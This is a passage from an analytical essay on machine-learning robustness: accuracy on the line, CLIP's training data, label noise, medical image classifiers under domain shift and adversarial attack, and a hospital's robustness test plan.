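Most of the models designed to be robust gained little or nothing on the natural shifts. Training on larger and more diverse data was the only approach that helped on several of these shifts, and its gains were mostly small. A network trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5 points of effective robustness. Another model, trained with the help of 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the trend predicted a loss of 8.6. Extra data brought much larger gains, up to 29.1 points, on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

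More training data did not by itself produce effective robustness. One network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Taori and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, the smallest with one thirty-second of the images. Networks trained on more images were more accurate on both test sets, but they stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies.

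*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to more than 3,000 models and to other tasks, such as classifying satellite images from later years and animals in photographs from new camera locations. For the satellite images, the line accounted for 98 percent of the variation. On small photographs, even old methods such as nearest neighbors, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training images, fell on the same line as modern networks. Training for longer or tuning the settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

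Miller and colleagues also offer a simple model of why this might happen. Suppose the inputs of two equally common classes are normally distributed around μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has an accuracy of

Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) )

The shift multiplies the class means by α and the spread by γ, and moves the means a distance β in a random direction Δ. The accuracy becomes

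Φ( (α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖) )

With thousands of inputs, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the weights, so θ·Δ is close to zero. That leaves

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

which is a straight line. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier that was 90 percent accurate drops to about 82 percent, and one that was 95 percent accurate drops to about 87 percent.

The derivation works only if the direction of the shift does not depend on the classifier. An attacker who knows the weights would choose Δ to oppose them, making the β term as harmful as possible. Miller and colleagues note that the relationship can then be far from linear, so the trend is no reason to expect a more accurate classifier to withstand attacks better.

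### What CLIP had already seen

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, was the first large exception to the ImageNet trend. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP's accuracy fell by 6 points on ImageNetV2, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models. Ordinary accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine accuracy on shifted data. The sceptic can still attribute the difference to broader training data, and Fang and colleagues found good evidence for this.

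"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their variety, the use of language in training, the use of language in testing, and the training objective. To isolate the effect of language in training, one experiment recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet images. It compared a network trained on the images and this text with one trained on the same images and ordinary class labels. The network that learned from text stayed close to the ImageNet trend. Another experiment trained a network on 15 million varied Flickr images without a language model, taking class labels from a simple search for class names in the captions. This network was about as accurate as one trained with CLIP's method on the same images. The paper concludes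 that the variety of the images was the main cause of CLIP's robustness, and that captions helped indirectly because nobody has to label the images by hand.

But varied training data could help in two ways. It might teach a model features that work on unfamiliar images, or it might just make fewer images unfamiliar. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tests the second explanation by removing the training images that were more similar to the test images than anything in ImageNet was, then training CLIP again without them. Performance hardly fell, which favors the first explanation.

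A year later, a stricter test favored the second. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) points out that the earlier pruning had removed near-copies of the test images but left plenty of other drawings and paintings. Such renditions made up at least 6.4 percent of the pruned collection, compared with 0.4 percent of ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell photographs from renditions and used it to assemble 57 million natural images. A CLIP model trained only on these did noticeably worse on renditions. The paper concludes that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalizing to new domains.

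"Illusion" is too harsh a word for someone who wants to classify drawings, because a model that has seen many drawings is better at classifying them. The result matters more for predicting performance on new kinds of data. If CLIP does well on drawings largely because it has seen drawings, a hospital can infer little from that about how CLIP would handle images from a scanner that didn't exist when the training data were collected. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar doubt about methods designed for domain shift, whose recent gains may come from the pretrained models they start with.

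Tests of common perturbations have the same weakness. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are easy to find in LAION, a public web collection on which many vision models train. ImageNet-C, the standard test of such defects, therefore no longer tests these models on unfamiliar conditions. *LAION-C* replaces it with six distortions unlikely to occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with unrelated image patches.

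The new test covered 58 vision models and two general-purpose multimodal models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Scores on a simplified ImageNet-C had levelled off, but scores on the new test varied widely, and it was difficult for the multimodal models too. One large model trained on LAION was 99.8 percent accurate on clean images, 88.2 percent on images with a checkerboard of bright and dark squares, 45.2 percent on mosaics and 24.6 percent on images with stickers. Its accuracy on clean images would have been little help in predicting the other three scores.

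Li and colleagues then trained the same model on the six distortions, which raised its accuracy to 80.6 percent on mosaics and 67.4 percent on stickers. This shows that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify them. But once a model has trained on a distortion, testing it on that distortion measures how well it handles familiar material, not how robust it is.

Some of the results support the sceptic. Nineteen people took the same test in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best participants on most distortions. A few years earlier, people had been far better than models at this kind of task. The models had probably never seen these distortions, so familiarity is unlikely to explain all of their progress.

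Still, the same images can be new data for one model and not for another, depending on what each was trained on. A hospital that doesn't know what data a vendor used for training can't tell whether it is measuring accuracy on new data.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues themselves reported exceptions. The exception most similar to the X-ray classifier's case is Camelyon17, the collection of tissue slides. Among models that were 95 percent accurate on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, which is chance, to 95 percent, so ordinary accuracy would have been close to useless for choosing a model.

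The line can also slope downward, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse after the shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows how label noise can cause this. To memorise wrong labels, a model has to find something that sets each mislabelled example apart, and it often uses features unrelated to the task. These features do little harm as long as they vary as they did in training, but after a shift their effects can add up and reduce accuracy.

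Suppose a linear classifier answers "pneumonia" when its total is above zero, and the relevant features of a patient's X-ray contribute 2. The classifier also gives a weight of 0.1 to each of 100 irrelevant features. If a new scanner shifts each of these by 0.3 in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 100 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3, from 2 to −1, and the classifier misses the pneumonia. With weights of 0.01, the total would fall by only 0.3. This kind of error can occur only if the shifts, taken together, lower the total.

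Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea by training more than 400 models on an existing set of satellite images in which the region of the world partly predicts the label. With correct labels, models with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher accuracy on shifted data. When half of the labels were corrupted, this relationship reversed among models that had completely memorised the training data. It stayed positive, but weaker, among models that hadn't, for example because their training had stopped early.

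In the simulations, more data raised ordinary accuracy but lowered accuracy on shifted data, because at a fixed error rate a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. Following the usual advice to collect more data could therefore make a model less robust when labels are noisy. However, the simulations used an extreme noise rate of one half, and the effect also required a misleading clue such as the region. Chest X-ray collections have both problems to some degree, since their labels contain many errors and their images contain clues to the hospital.

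If such clues are common, the line may still hold so often because using them rarely lowers a model's score on the tests. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a misleading clue, and proves that the line disappears under those conditions. Most leading test sets still show the line, so they are poor tests for this fault. The paper recommends looking for test sets in which a real event, such as a pandemic, changed the relationship between clue and answer.

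This weakens the line as evidence, but it doesn't show that most real shifts are of the harmful kind. If researchers kept only the tests on which the line fails, they would make ordinary accuracy look worse than it is. A hospital needs to know how often it will encounter the harmful shifts.

A positive correlation across a whole test set can also hide a negative one within a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormal finding. The training data came from four collections and the shifted test data from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. Across models, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86. They then searched for the subset of test images with the lowest correlation, and found one of 55,000 images (77 percent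 of the 71,433) where it was −0.60.

Suppose model A is 75 percent accurate on 77 percent of patients and 60 percent accurate on the rest, while model B is 73 percent accurate on the first group and 80 percent accurate on the second. B is more accurate overall, at 74.6 percent compared with 71.6 percent for A, but A is more accurate on the larger group.

Searching enough subsets will turn up some unusual ones by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and measured the correlations with another. The reversal was weaker but still present when the two groups had entirely different network designs. The selected images were not simply the hardest, because the correlation was close to zero on the images that were misclassified most often. In the chest X-rays, the models that did better overall did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or certain conditions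 of the lining around the lungs.

The reversed subset ranged from 6 percent of a set of sketches to the 77 percent of the X-rays. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model" for 6 to 75 percent of new data. That claim is stronger than the correlations support. A negative correlation across many models means that models that are better on average tend to do worse on those images, but the best one may not come last.

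The pattern looked different for vision-language models, which Salaudeen and colleagues used without training them on the task. On the selected subsets, these models' ordinary and shifted accuracies were still positively correlated, from 0.62 on one set of photographs to 0.94 on the X-rays and 1.00 on the tissue slides. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as support for the sceptic's view that larger and more broadly trained models escape the problem. The models hadn't trained on the "ordinary" data for the task, so both sets may have been new to them, or they may have seen both on the web. The subsets were also chosen to expose the mistakes of other models.

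### Whether the concept reduces to generalization

The sceptic can concede that ordinary accuracy doesn't always predict accuracy on new data and still hold that robustness is only accuracy on new data. If ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy at a new hospital, one should measure accuracy at that hospital, and if an average hides poor accuracy on one group, one should measure accuracy on that group. Both are still measurements of accuracy on new data.

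Freiesleben and Grote reject this claim too. They first consider generalization in the narrow sense, accuracy on unseen data from the same distribution, which they regard as necessary for robustness but not sufficient because it assumes that conditions stay the same. The sceptic can agree, since the claim was about data from *different* distributions, which researchers call out-of-distribution generalization.

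Freiesleben and Grote object that this broader notion has no clear standard of success, because it leaves open which distributions a model must handle, how much accuracy it may lose, and whether it must also do well on ordinary data. The objection is weak, because a sceptic can require the classifier to lose no more than two points of accuracy at each of five named hospitals, which is as precise as anything in their framework. Their own definition also leaves these matters open until someone specifies them.

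They treat extrapolation, predicting for inputs outside the range of the training data, as at most one type of robustness, because it assumes that the relationship between inputs and answers stays the same. Robustness doesn't require that assumption. In their example, a model learns in 2020 that a dry cough and a lost sense of smell point to COVID-19, but by late 2022 new variants cause these symptoms less often. They are right about extrapolation, but the sceptic can accept this, because measuring the model's accuracy on patients from 2022 would reveal the problem.

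Estimates of uncertainty are closer to robustness, but they weight each possible situation by its probability, whereas a single bad case in the chosen range is enough to make a model not robust. Suppose a scanner fault has a 1 percent chance of occurring and would lower a classifier's accuracy by 40 points. The expected loss is only 0.4 points, but the classifier isn't robust over any range that includes the fault unless the tolerance is at least 40 points. Freiesleben and Grote add that nobody can assign sensible probabilities to many of the conditions a model may face. A sceptic could reply that the average and the worst case are two summaries of the same accuracies, and that a developer can report accuracy under each condition without assigning any probabilities. This objection is hard to fault for domain shift and common perturbations.

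A sceptic who equates robustness with accuracy on new data has more trouble with attacks. The attacker builds images to fool a particular classifier, so even if we call them "new data", different classifiers are tested on different images. Accuracy on any such set is also only an upper limit on accuracy under attack, since a stronger attack could lower it. To say what the classifier should withstand, the sceptic has to describe the range of allowed changes, which is already most of Freiesleben and Grote's definition of robustness.

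Accuracy also can't replace robustness when something other than accuracy has to stay stable. A saliency map can change completely while every prediction stays correct. The sceptic might reply that the stability of explanations is a separate subject and shouldn't be called robustness. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but it makes the claim true only by narrowing the definition of robustness.

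Freiesleben and Grote's last objection is that robustness is a causal concept. The sceptic can reply that changing something produces a new distribution, on which one can measure accuracy as usual. That reply works only if somebody actually makes the change, not if the new data merely happen to differ. In the earlier example of blurred X-rays, accuracy fell by 10 points, but blur itself caused only 3 points of the drop. A hospital deciding whether to pay for a scanner that reduces blur needs the 3-point figure, but measuring accuracy on next year's blurred X-rays would give it the 10-point one.

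## The view that the setting decides which robustness matters

A hospital that takes the sceptic's advice and measures accuracy on new data still has to choose the data. It could collect X-rays from another hospital, from its own wards next winter, or from someone trying to fool the classifier. It also has to decide whether missed pneumonias matter more than false alarms. Tamponi and colleagues argue that no general notion of robustness can settle these choices, because a system that is robust in one setting may not be robust in another.

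Tamponi and colleagues distinguish "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that has to stay stable, from "robustness to what", the kind of change it has to withstand. These are close to the target and the modifier in Freiesleben and Grote's definition, but Tamponi and colleagues also try to explain how a developer should choose them. They name three "contextual drivers": the use case, the data and the model.

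The use case is the system's field, its task and the conditions in which it works. A classifier for CT scans, for example, may have to handle different scanners, patient sizes and radiation doses. The type of data determines what form a change can take. An image can lose sharpness, while a written report can contain typing mistakes, substituted words or an unfamiliar style. The model matters because different designs have different weaknesses. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network, has made models more accurate but some of them easier to attack.

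The model seems to play a different role from the other two. Patients move during an X-ray whichever network later reads the image, so choosing a different network can't make blur matter less to the hospital. The choice does affect how well the classifier handles blur, so knowing which network is used helps a tester decide where to look for failures.

### How the target varies

Tamponi and colleagues illustrate the choice of target with two systems that select items from a stream. Precision is the share of selected items that belong in the selection, and recall is the share of items belonging there that the system selects. A child-safety filter, which selects videos fit for children, should favor precision, since blocking some harmless videos is better than showing a harmful one. A shoplifting detector selects shoppers who seem to be stealing, and a shop may prefer high recall, accepting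 false alerts to miss few thieves.

Suppose dim footage makes both systems less confident, so that each selects less. Out of 900 harmless and 100 harmful videos, the filter normally lets through 600 harmless ones and 3 harmful ones, for a precision of 99.5 percent and a recall of 67 percent. With dim footage it lets through 450 and 2, for a precision of 99.6 percent and a recall of 50 percent. The detector normally catches 90 of 100 thieves and raises 300 false alerts. With dim footage it catches 60 and raises 150, so its precision rises from 23 to 29 percent and its recall drops from 90 to 60 percent. Although recall falls and precision doesn't in both systems, the filter still protects children, while the detector now misses 40 of the 100 thieves.

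A single system can also do well on one target and badly on another. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas, has published analyses in which its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But in November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones and that one had tried to pass a police traffic break.

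If a car drives into a work zone and nobody gets hurt, the injury figures don't include the incident, so they could stay excellent while the problem continued. Even if a few cars entering work zones did injure people, those injuries would hardly change an average over many millions of miles. The injury rate is still the better guide for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver in the city, but a road crew working behind a line of cones needs to know whether the cars stay out of closed lanes.

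### Two medical classifiers and their tests

Tamponi and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison of two medical image classifiers. Both are convolutional neural networks, the standard design for images in the 2010s, and both help diagnose disease, but their developers tested them in completely different ways.

In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet to sort kidney cancers into three subtypes from microscope slides. Tamponi and colleagues describe the task as detecting cancer, but all the patients had it. The training slides came from 897 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and the test slides came from 249 patients in Aachen, Germany. The network reached an average AUC of 0.960.

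The main attack, projected gradient descent, lowered the AUC to 0.919, 0.749 and 0.429 at three increasing strengths. A doctor shown sample images began to notice the noise only at more than 100 times the highest of these strengths. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues then ran six attacks on 450 small sections of the slides. At the highest strength, the five attacks that add noise succeeded on between 24 and 50 percent of the sections. The sixth, AdvDrop, which removes fine detail instead, succeeded on 56 percent at its highest setting.

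The choice of network made a large difference. A vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a series of patches, was about as accurate on clean slides (0.958) but still had an AUC of 0.827 under the strongest version of the main attack. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that pathology software should rely on transformers. That advice looks less safe now because *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (June 2026) describes attacks on large pathology models built around transformers.

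In *Deep Learning for Automated Classification of Tuberculosis-Related Chest X-Ray*, Sathitratanacheewin and Pongpirul (2018) trained the other classifier to detect tuberculosis, using X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China. Of the 662 Shenzhen images, 326 showed signs of the disease. They then tested the classifier on 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health in Maryland, without running any attacks. The AUC was 0.985 on the training images, 0.850 on the held-out Shenzhen images (about 66 of them), and 0.705 on the American ones. Almost half of the total drop therefore occurred between two sets of images from the same hospital.

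The American figure is hard to interpret because those images have no labels for tuberculosis. Their labels cover 14 other findings, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart, so Sathitratanacheewin and Pongpirul could only measure how well the network separated normal X-rays from abnormal ones. Even a perfect tuberculosis detector would do badly on this test, with an AUC close to 0.5, because it would give equally low scores to a healthy patient and to one with an enlarged heart. The test changed both the task and the country, so the AUC alone doesn't show how much each affected the result.

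At a threshold that wrongly flagged 18 percent of the healthy patients in Shenzhen, the network labeled 36.5 percent of the abnormal American X-rays as tuberculosis. Many lung conditions resemble tuberculosis on an X-ray, so most of these were probably false alarms. The network had been trained only on tuberculosis and normal lungs, so it had never been trained to distinguish tuberculosis from other diseases.

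### Whether the choice of tests was justified

Tamponi and colleagues explain the difference by the settings. They consider deliberate manipulation a plausible risk in digital pathology, while the X-ray classifier has to cope with new populations. But the two teams also set out to study different things, which is enough to explain their different tests. The comparison shows that researchers assess similar tools differently, but it is weaker evidence that the tools needed different assessments. Slides and X-rays are both digital files that pass through a hospital's computers, and *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* reports that attacks easily mislead ordinary chest X-ray networks too.

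Testing the tuberculosis classifier on a new population was clearly right. Countries that screen for tuberculosis would often use software trained elsewhere, and in 2016 the World Health Organization had declined to make any recommendation on such software, partly because of doubts about whether the results would generalize. But the test data were poorly chosen. X-rays from a second country with confirmed cases of tuberculosis would have shown whether the classifier worked on a new population.

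It is less clear how much attacks matter for the kidney classifier. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues point out that cyberattacks can target medical software and that a wrong classification could be lethal. But Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, write that the people who create adversarial examples are usually those developing or validating models, and that real clinics don't encounter them. This is some reason to give attacks a lower priority, though clinics that have only just begun to use such software would have had little chance to encounter them.

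Differences between hospitals are a better-documented problem in pathology. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examines large models that turn slides into lists of numbers for other programs to use, and tests whether slides with similar numbers tend to share a cancer type or a hospital of origin. Cancer type had the stronger influence in only one model. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the study covered ten models, and for all but one, the hospital could be predicted from the numbers with 93 to 99 percent accuracy.

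The kidney study did include a change of hospital, since the network was trained on the Atlas and tested on data from Aachen. But Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used the Aachen result as the baseline for their attacks, so their robustness figures leave out any accuracy lost in the move. A hospital buying the classifier would first want to know the size of that loss, and would also want the attack results if outsiders could tamper with its files.

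### From four questions to a list of tests

Freiesleben and Grote suggest four questions for finding out which kinds of robustness are at stake:

1. Are the data in deployment similar to the training data?
2. Do they change naturally over time?
3. Does the environment adapt strategically to the model, in ways that make its predictions worse?
4. Does the use of the model itself affect the environment?

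The four answers identify kinds of change, which are the modifiers, but a hospital needs more to design a test. It should first define the target by writing down what the classifier is for and which error would do the most harm. Then, for each modifier, it has to describe the range of changes it expects and work out how much loss in performance its staff and patients could tolerate. It should do all this before seeing any results, or it may be tempted to set the tolerance at a level the classifier passes.

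Suppose the hospital wants the X-ray classifier to sort the night's images so that the radiologist on duty reads likely pneumonias first. A radiologist will read the rest in the morning. The most harmful error is a missed pneumonia, because treatment then starts hours late. False alarms matter too, because the radiologist on duty can read only 60 images promptly. The targets are therefore the share of pneumonias that the classifier flags and the share of patients without pneumonia that it flags.

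On a typical night, 20 of 200 X-rays show pneumonia. If the classifier flags 90 percent of these and 15 percent of the others, the radiologist gets 18 + 27 = 45 images. The radiologist has room for 15 more false alarms, so the false alarm rate could rise to 42 out of 180, or about 23 percent. In winter, 40 of the 200 X-rays show pneumonia, and the same classifier produces 36 + 24 = 60 flags. The tolerance for extra false alarms is therefore eight percentage points for most of the year and zero in winter. The hospital's doctors can't calculate a tolerance for missed pneumonias this way, so they have to make a judgment. Suppose they decide that the classifier must always catch at least 85 percent of pneumonias.

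The hospital's plan might look like this.

| Question | Answer | Test | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data? | No, the patients and scanners differ | Local X-rays with labels from two radiologists, scored separately for each scanner | At least 85 percent of pneumonias caught, at most 15 percent false alarms |
| Similar to the training data? | No, night patients are sicker and move more | Sharp local X-rays, blurred as much as the worst images from the wards | The same |
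| Natural change over time? | Yes, through the seasons and scanner updates | A new local sample every season and after every update | The same |
| Strategic adaptation? | No, images come straight from the hospital's own scanners | None, unless outsiders gain access | None |
| Effects of the model itself? | Yes, radiologists may start to trust the flags | Flags hidden for a random 5 percent of X-rays | The same, judged against radiologists' reports on those X-rays |

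The first test needs enough patients with pneumonia. With 400 cases, a measured rate of 90 percent has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the hospital could be fairly confident that the true rate is above 85 percent. With 39 cases, the number in Zech and colleagues' data from Indiana, the standard error would be 4.8 points, and a classifier that misses too many cases could easily pass. At 20 cases a night, collecting 400 would take about three weeks.

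The last row deals with the risk that radiologists begin to agree with the classifier out of habit, so that their reports make it look more accurate than it is. Hiding some of the flags keeps a set of reports that the classifier hasn't influenced. Freiesleben and Grote mention a similar effect, in which patients who distrust the algorithm avoid a hospital that uses it for triage. The classifier would then be working on a different population from the one it trained on.

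The same classifier would need a different plan in another setting. If an insurer used it to decide whether to pay for treatment, the people submitting X-rays could profit from changing its output. The answer to the third question would then be yes, and the insurer would need a threat model and tests with strong attacks.

The four questions don't cover wrong training labels, but the hospital can still detect much of the damage from these labels if its own test X-rays are labeled accurately.

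### What health researchers test in practice

Balendran and colleagues' review shows more broadly how robustness testing varies with the setting. They screened thousands of records and kept 274 studies of machine learning in healthcare, published up to March 2023. They found eight concepts of robustness, four of which roughly match label noise, domain shift, common perturbations and adversarial examples. The other four concern missing data, classes with very few examples, the selection of input features, and choices in building and training the model.

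The robustness concerns varied with the type of data and model. Attacks came up in 22 percent of the applications that used images and 7 percent of those that used physiological signals such as heart traces. Only one study attacked clinical notes. All the applications that dealt with attacks used deep learning (neural networks with many layers). Missing data came up mostly with clinical records, where gaps are common.

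These patterns fit Tamponi and colleagues' account, but they reflect what researchers chose to study, which may differ from what patients needed. Researchers can create an attack on a public image collection with only a computer, but they may need X-rays from several countries to test a domain shift properly. Balendran and colleagues attribute the large number of lung studies partly to the free availability of one big X-ray collection.

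More recent evidence suggests that many developers don't fit their tests to the setting. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, looked at more than 50 large medical models that can serve many purposes. They found no robustness assessment for 31.4 percent of the models. The most common evidence was similar performance on several data sets, which they found for 33.3 percent. They consider this evidence weak because how the data sets relate to each other is generally unknown. Only 9.8 percent of the models were tested on data from outside sites.

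They propose giving each task a "robustness specification", a list of the situations that matter most for it. Their example for a chatbot that advises on non-prescription medicines includes incomplete information about the patient, harmful drug interactions, misspelled questions, and requests for drugs that don't exist. Their example for a program that drafts reports on MRI scans includes scanners from the four largest makers and common image defects. The program may refuse the task if an image is too poor, so robustness sometimes means declining to answer.

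Xian and colleagues contrast this approach with tests that set a mathematical limit, such as a maximum number of changed characters. A test with a random string of characters may stay within the limit but be of little use to a pharmacist, while a plausible remark about the wrong drug may exceed the limit and be much more dangerous. But their example specifications don't include tolerances, so they are incomplete by Freiesleben and Grote's standard. "Extensively tested" for drug interactions, for instance, could mean one error in ten or one in ten thousand.

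### Easy tests and lost comparisons

If the right test depends on the setting, a developer can describe the setting in whatever way makes the test easy. A vendor could claim that nobody would attack its classifier, or that every customer has the same scanner. There is reason to worry about this, because *Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays* cites a finding that 80 percent of published studies on X-ray software for tuberculosis either used the same databases for training and testing or didn't report which databases they used for testing.

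Some of the remedies are simple. *ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), a set of reporting guidelines for health economics research, asks authors who skip robustness tests to explain why the tests didn't apply. Xian and colleagues want the research community to endorse specifications, so that vendors can't write their own. A hospital can also answer the four questions itself, since it knows its scanners and patients better than the vendor does. These measures make a bad choice of test easier to notice, but they don't help a buyer who lacks the time or expertise to check.

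The designer of a universal score also has to choose what to test, so such a score wouldn't remove the problem. The better argument for general scores is that the choice would at least be the same for everyone. A buyer can't compare one vendor's accuracy at five hospitals with another's accuracy on blurred images.

A shared list of changes to test in each field could restore most of the comparisons that buyers need. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides one for medical images, with 12 general kinds of change and 28 specific to medicine. When models answered questions about altered images, the specialised medical models lost less than 20 percent of their performance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from 2025, lost 54 percent. A hospital can use that result to choose among these models. The result would not help anyone compare an X-ray classifier with a shoplifting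 detector, but no buyer has to choose between those. Tamponi and colleagues want European standards to combine common principles with such lists for each domain.

Shared lists can also fail to match the setting they are supposed to represent. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies of medical language models and judged that only 11 tested situations a clinician might plausibly encounter. Many of the others used deliberate deception, which is a reasonable test for a public chatbot but less so for a tool that only doctors use.

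### Changes that nobody listed

Even a list of tests that fits the setting well covers only the changes its writers thought of. Testers can estimate how a system will handle other changes by withholding some from its developers. For example, the developers might prepare the system for blur and noise, and an independent tester would then measure its accuracy under changes not used in training.

The kidney study allows such a test, though Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues didn't present it as one. They retrained the ResNet on slides altered by projected gradient descent, then ran all six attacks again. The table shows how often each attack succeeded at its highest regular strength.

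| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained against projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 50.2 percent | 6.7 percent |
| Fast gradient sign method | 46.0 percent | 6.4 percent |
| Fast adaptive boundary | 44.4 percent | 6.7 percent |
| Square | 24.0 percent | 2.0 percent |
| AutoAttack | 48.7 percent | 6.9 percent |
| AdvDrop | 55.8 percent | 75.8 percent |

The protection carried over to four attacks that the network hadn't trained against, but three of them were similar to the attack used in training. The fast gradient sign method is a one-step version of projected gradient descent, the fast adaptive boundary attack also follows the gradient, and AutoAttack includes projected gradient descent. The square attack doesn't use gradients, but it also adds small amounts of noise. Against AdvDrop, which removes detail, the retrained network did worse than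 the original. Testing the retrained network only on withheld attacks that add noise would have greatly overstated its robustness to new attacks.

Testers should therefore withhold whole families of changes, grouped by how they alter the image, and report the result for each family separately. For the X-ray classifier, a developer might train on blur and noise while the tester withholds images from one make of scanner and images with parts of the chest cut off. If accuracy stays high on both, that is some evidence that the classifier will also be accurate under other changes it was not trained on. If accuracy stays high on only one, the average of the two results would be misleading.

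A withheld test also becomes less useful once developers know what is in it, because they can train for it, as Li and colleagues did with the mosaics and stickers of *LAION-C*. Testers then need new changes. For medical language models, *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes "dynamic red-teaming", which probes models beyond a fixed set of questions. Developers then find it harder to prepare for the exact test, though somebody still has to decide what kinds of variation to try.

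No method of this sort can include a change that nobody has imagined. Balendran and colleagues compare this problem to the rare side effects of new drugs, which may appear only after many people have taken them. After thalidomide, a drug that harmed unborn children, health authorities set up systems to monitor medicines already on sale, and researchers now discuss doing the same for medical algorithms. The seasonal samples and hidden flags in the hospital's plan would provide this kind of monitoring, but they could reveal an unexpected drop in accuracy only after it had affected some patients.

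## Whether robustness of one kind brings another

No hospital can test its classifier against every possible change. If robustness to the changes it tested also brought robustness to the rest, a single score would be enough, whichever kind it measured. The sceptic would also expect the kinds to improve together, along with ordinary accuracy. If they are unrelated or in conflict, the hospital has to decide which ones it needs, as Tamponi and colleagues argue. Freiesleben and Grote's definition is compatible with any of these results.

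### Noise, blur and attacks

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) reported one of the first broad experiments on this question in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to sort photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish, with 10,000 images per class. They scored robustness as accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on clean ones.

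The ordinary network scored 0.81 on Gaussian noise, 0.79 on salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels) and 0.87 on speckle. After training on any one of these, it scored 0.96–0.99 on all three. The pattern was much the same for four types of blur, where scores rose from 0.61–0.80 to 0.89–0.99.

Little of this protection carried over to unrelated changes. Laugros and colleagues report that robustness to blur doesn't help with Gaussian noise. Even a network trained on nine other changes, from rotation to color shifts, improved only from 0.81 to 0.83 on Gaussian noise, which they had left out of its training.

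Laugros and colleagues then compared robustness to common perturbations with robustness to attacks. Training a network on all ten common perturbations raised its average score on them from 0.85 to 0.97. Its score against projected gradient descent, by an attacker with a full copy of the network, rose only from 0.00 to 0.01. Four adversarially trained networks scored between 0.27 and 0.42 against the same attack, but they averaged 0.84 or 0.85 on the common perturbations, no better than the ordinary network. They concluded that the two kinds of robustness are "independent attributes".

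The first half of this result is convincing because training on common changes gave almost no protection against attacks. The second half depends on an average of widely differing results. The table compares the ordinary network with the one trained against projected gradient descent.

| Change | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
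| Electrical interference | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Obstruction | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Color | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Adversarial training helped a lot with blur and noise and did about as much harm with contrast, brightness and translation. "Independent" is therefore too strong a word, because it suggests adversarial training has no effect on the other scores. The equal averages also depend on which changes we include and how we weight them. If we count noise three times and blur four times, roughly as ImageNet-C does, adversarial training raises the average from 0.83 to 0.88. If we leave both out, it lowers the average from 0.86 to 0.83.

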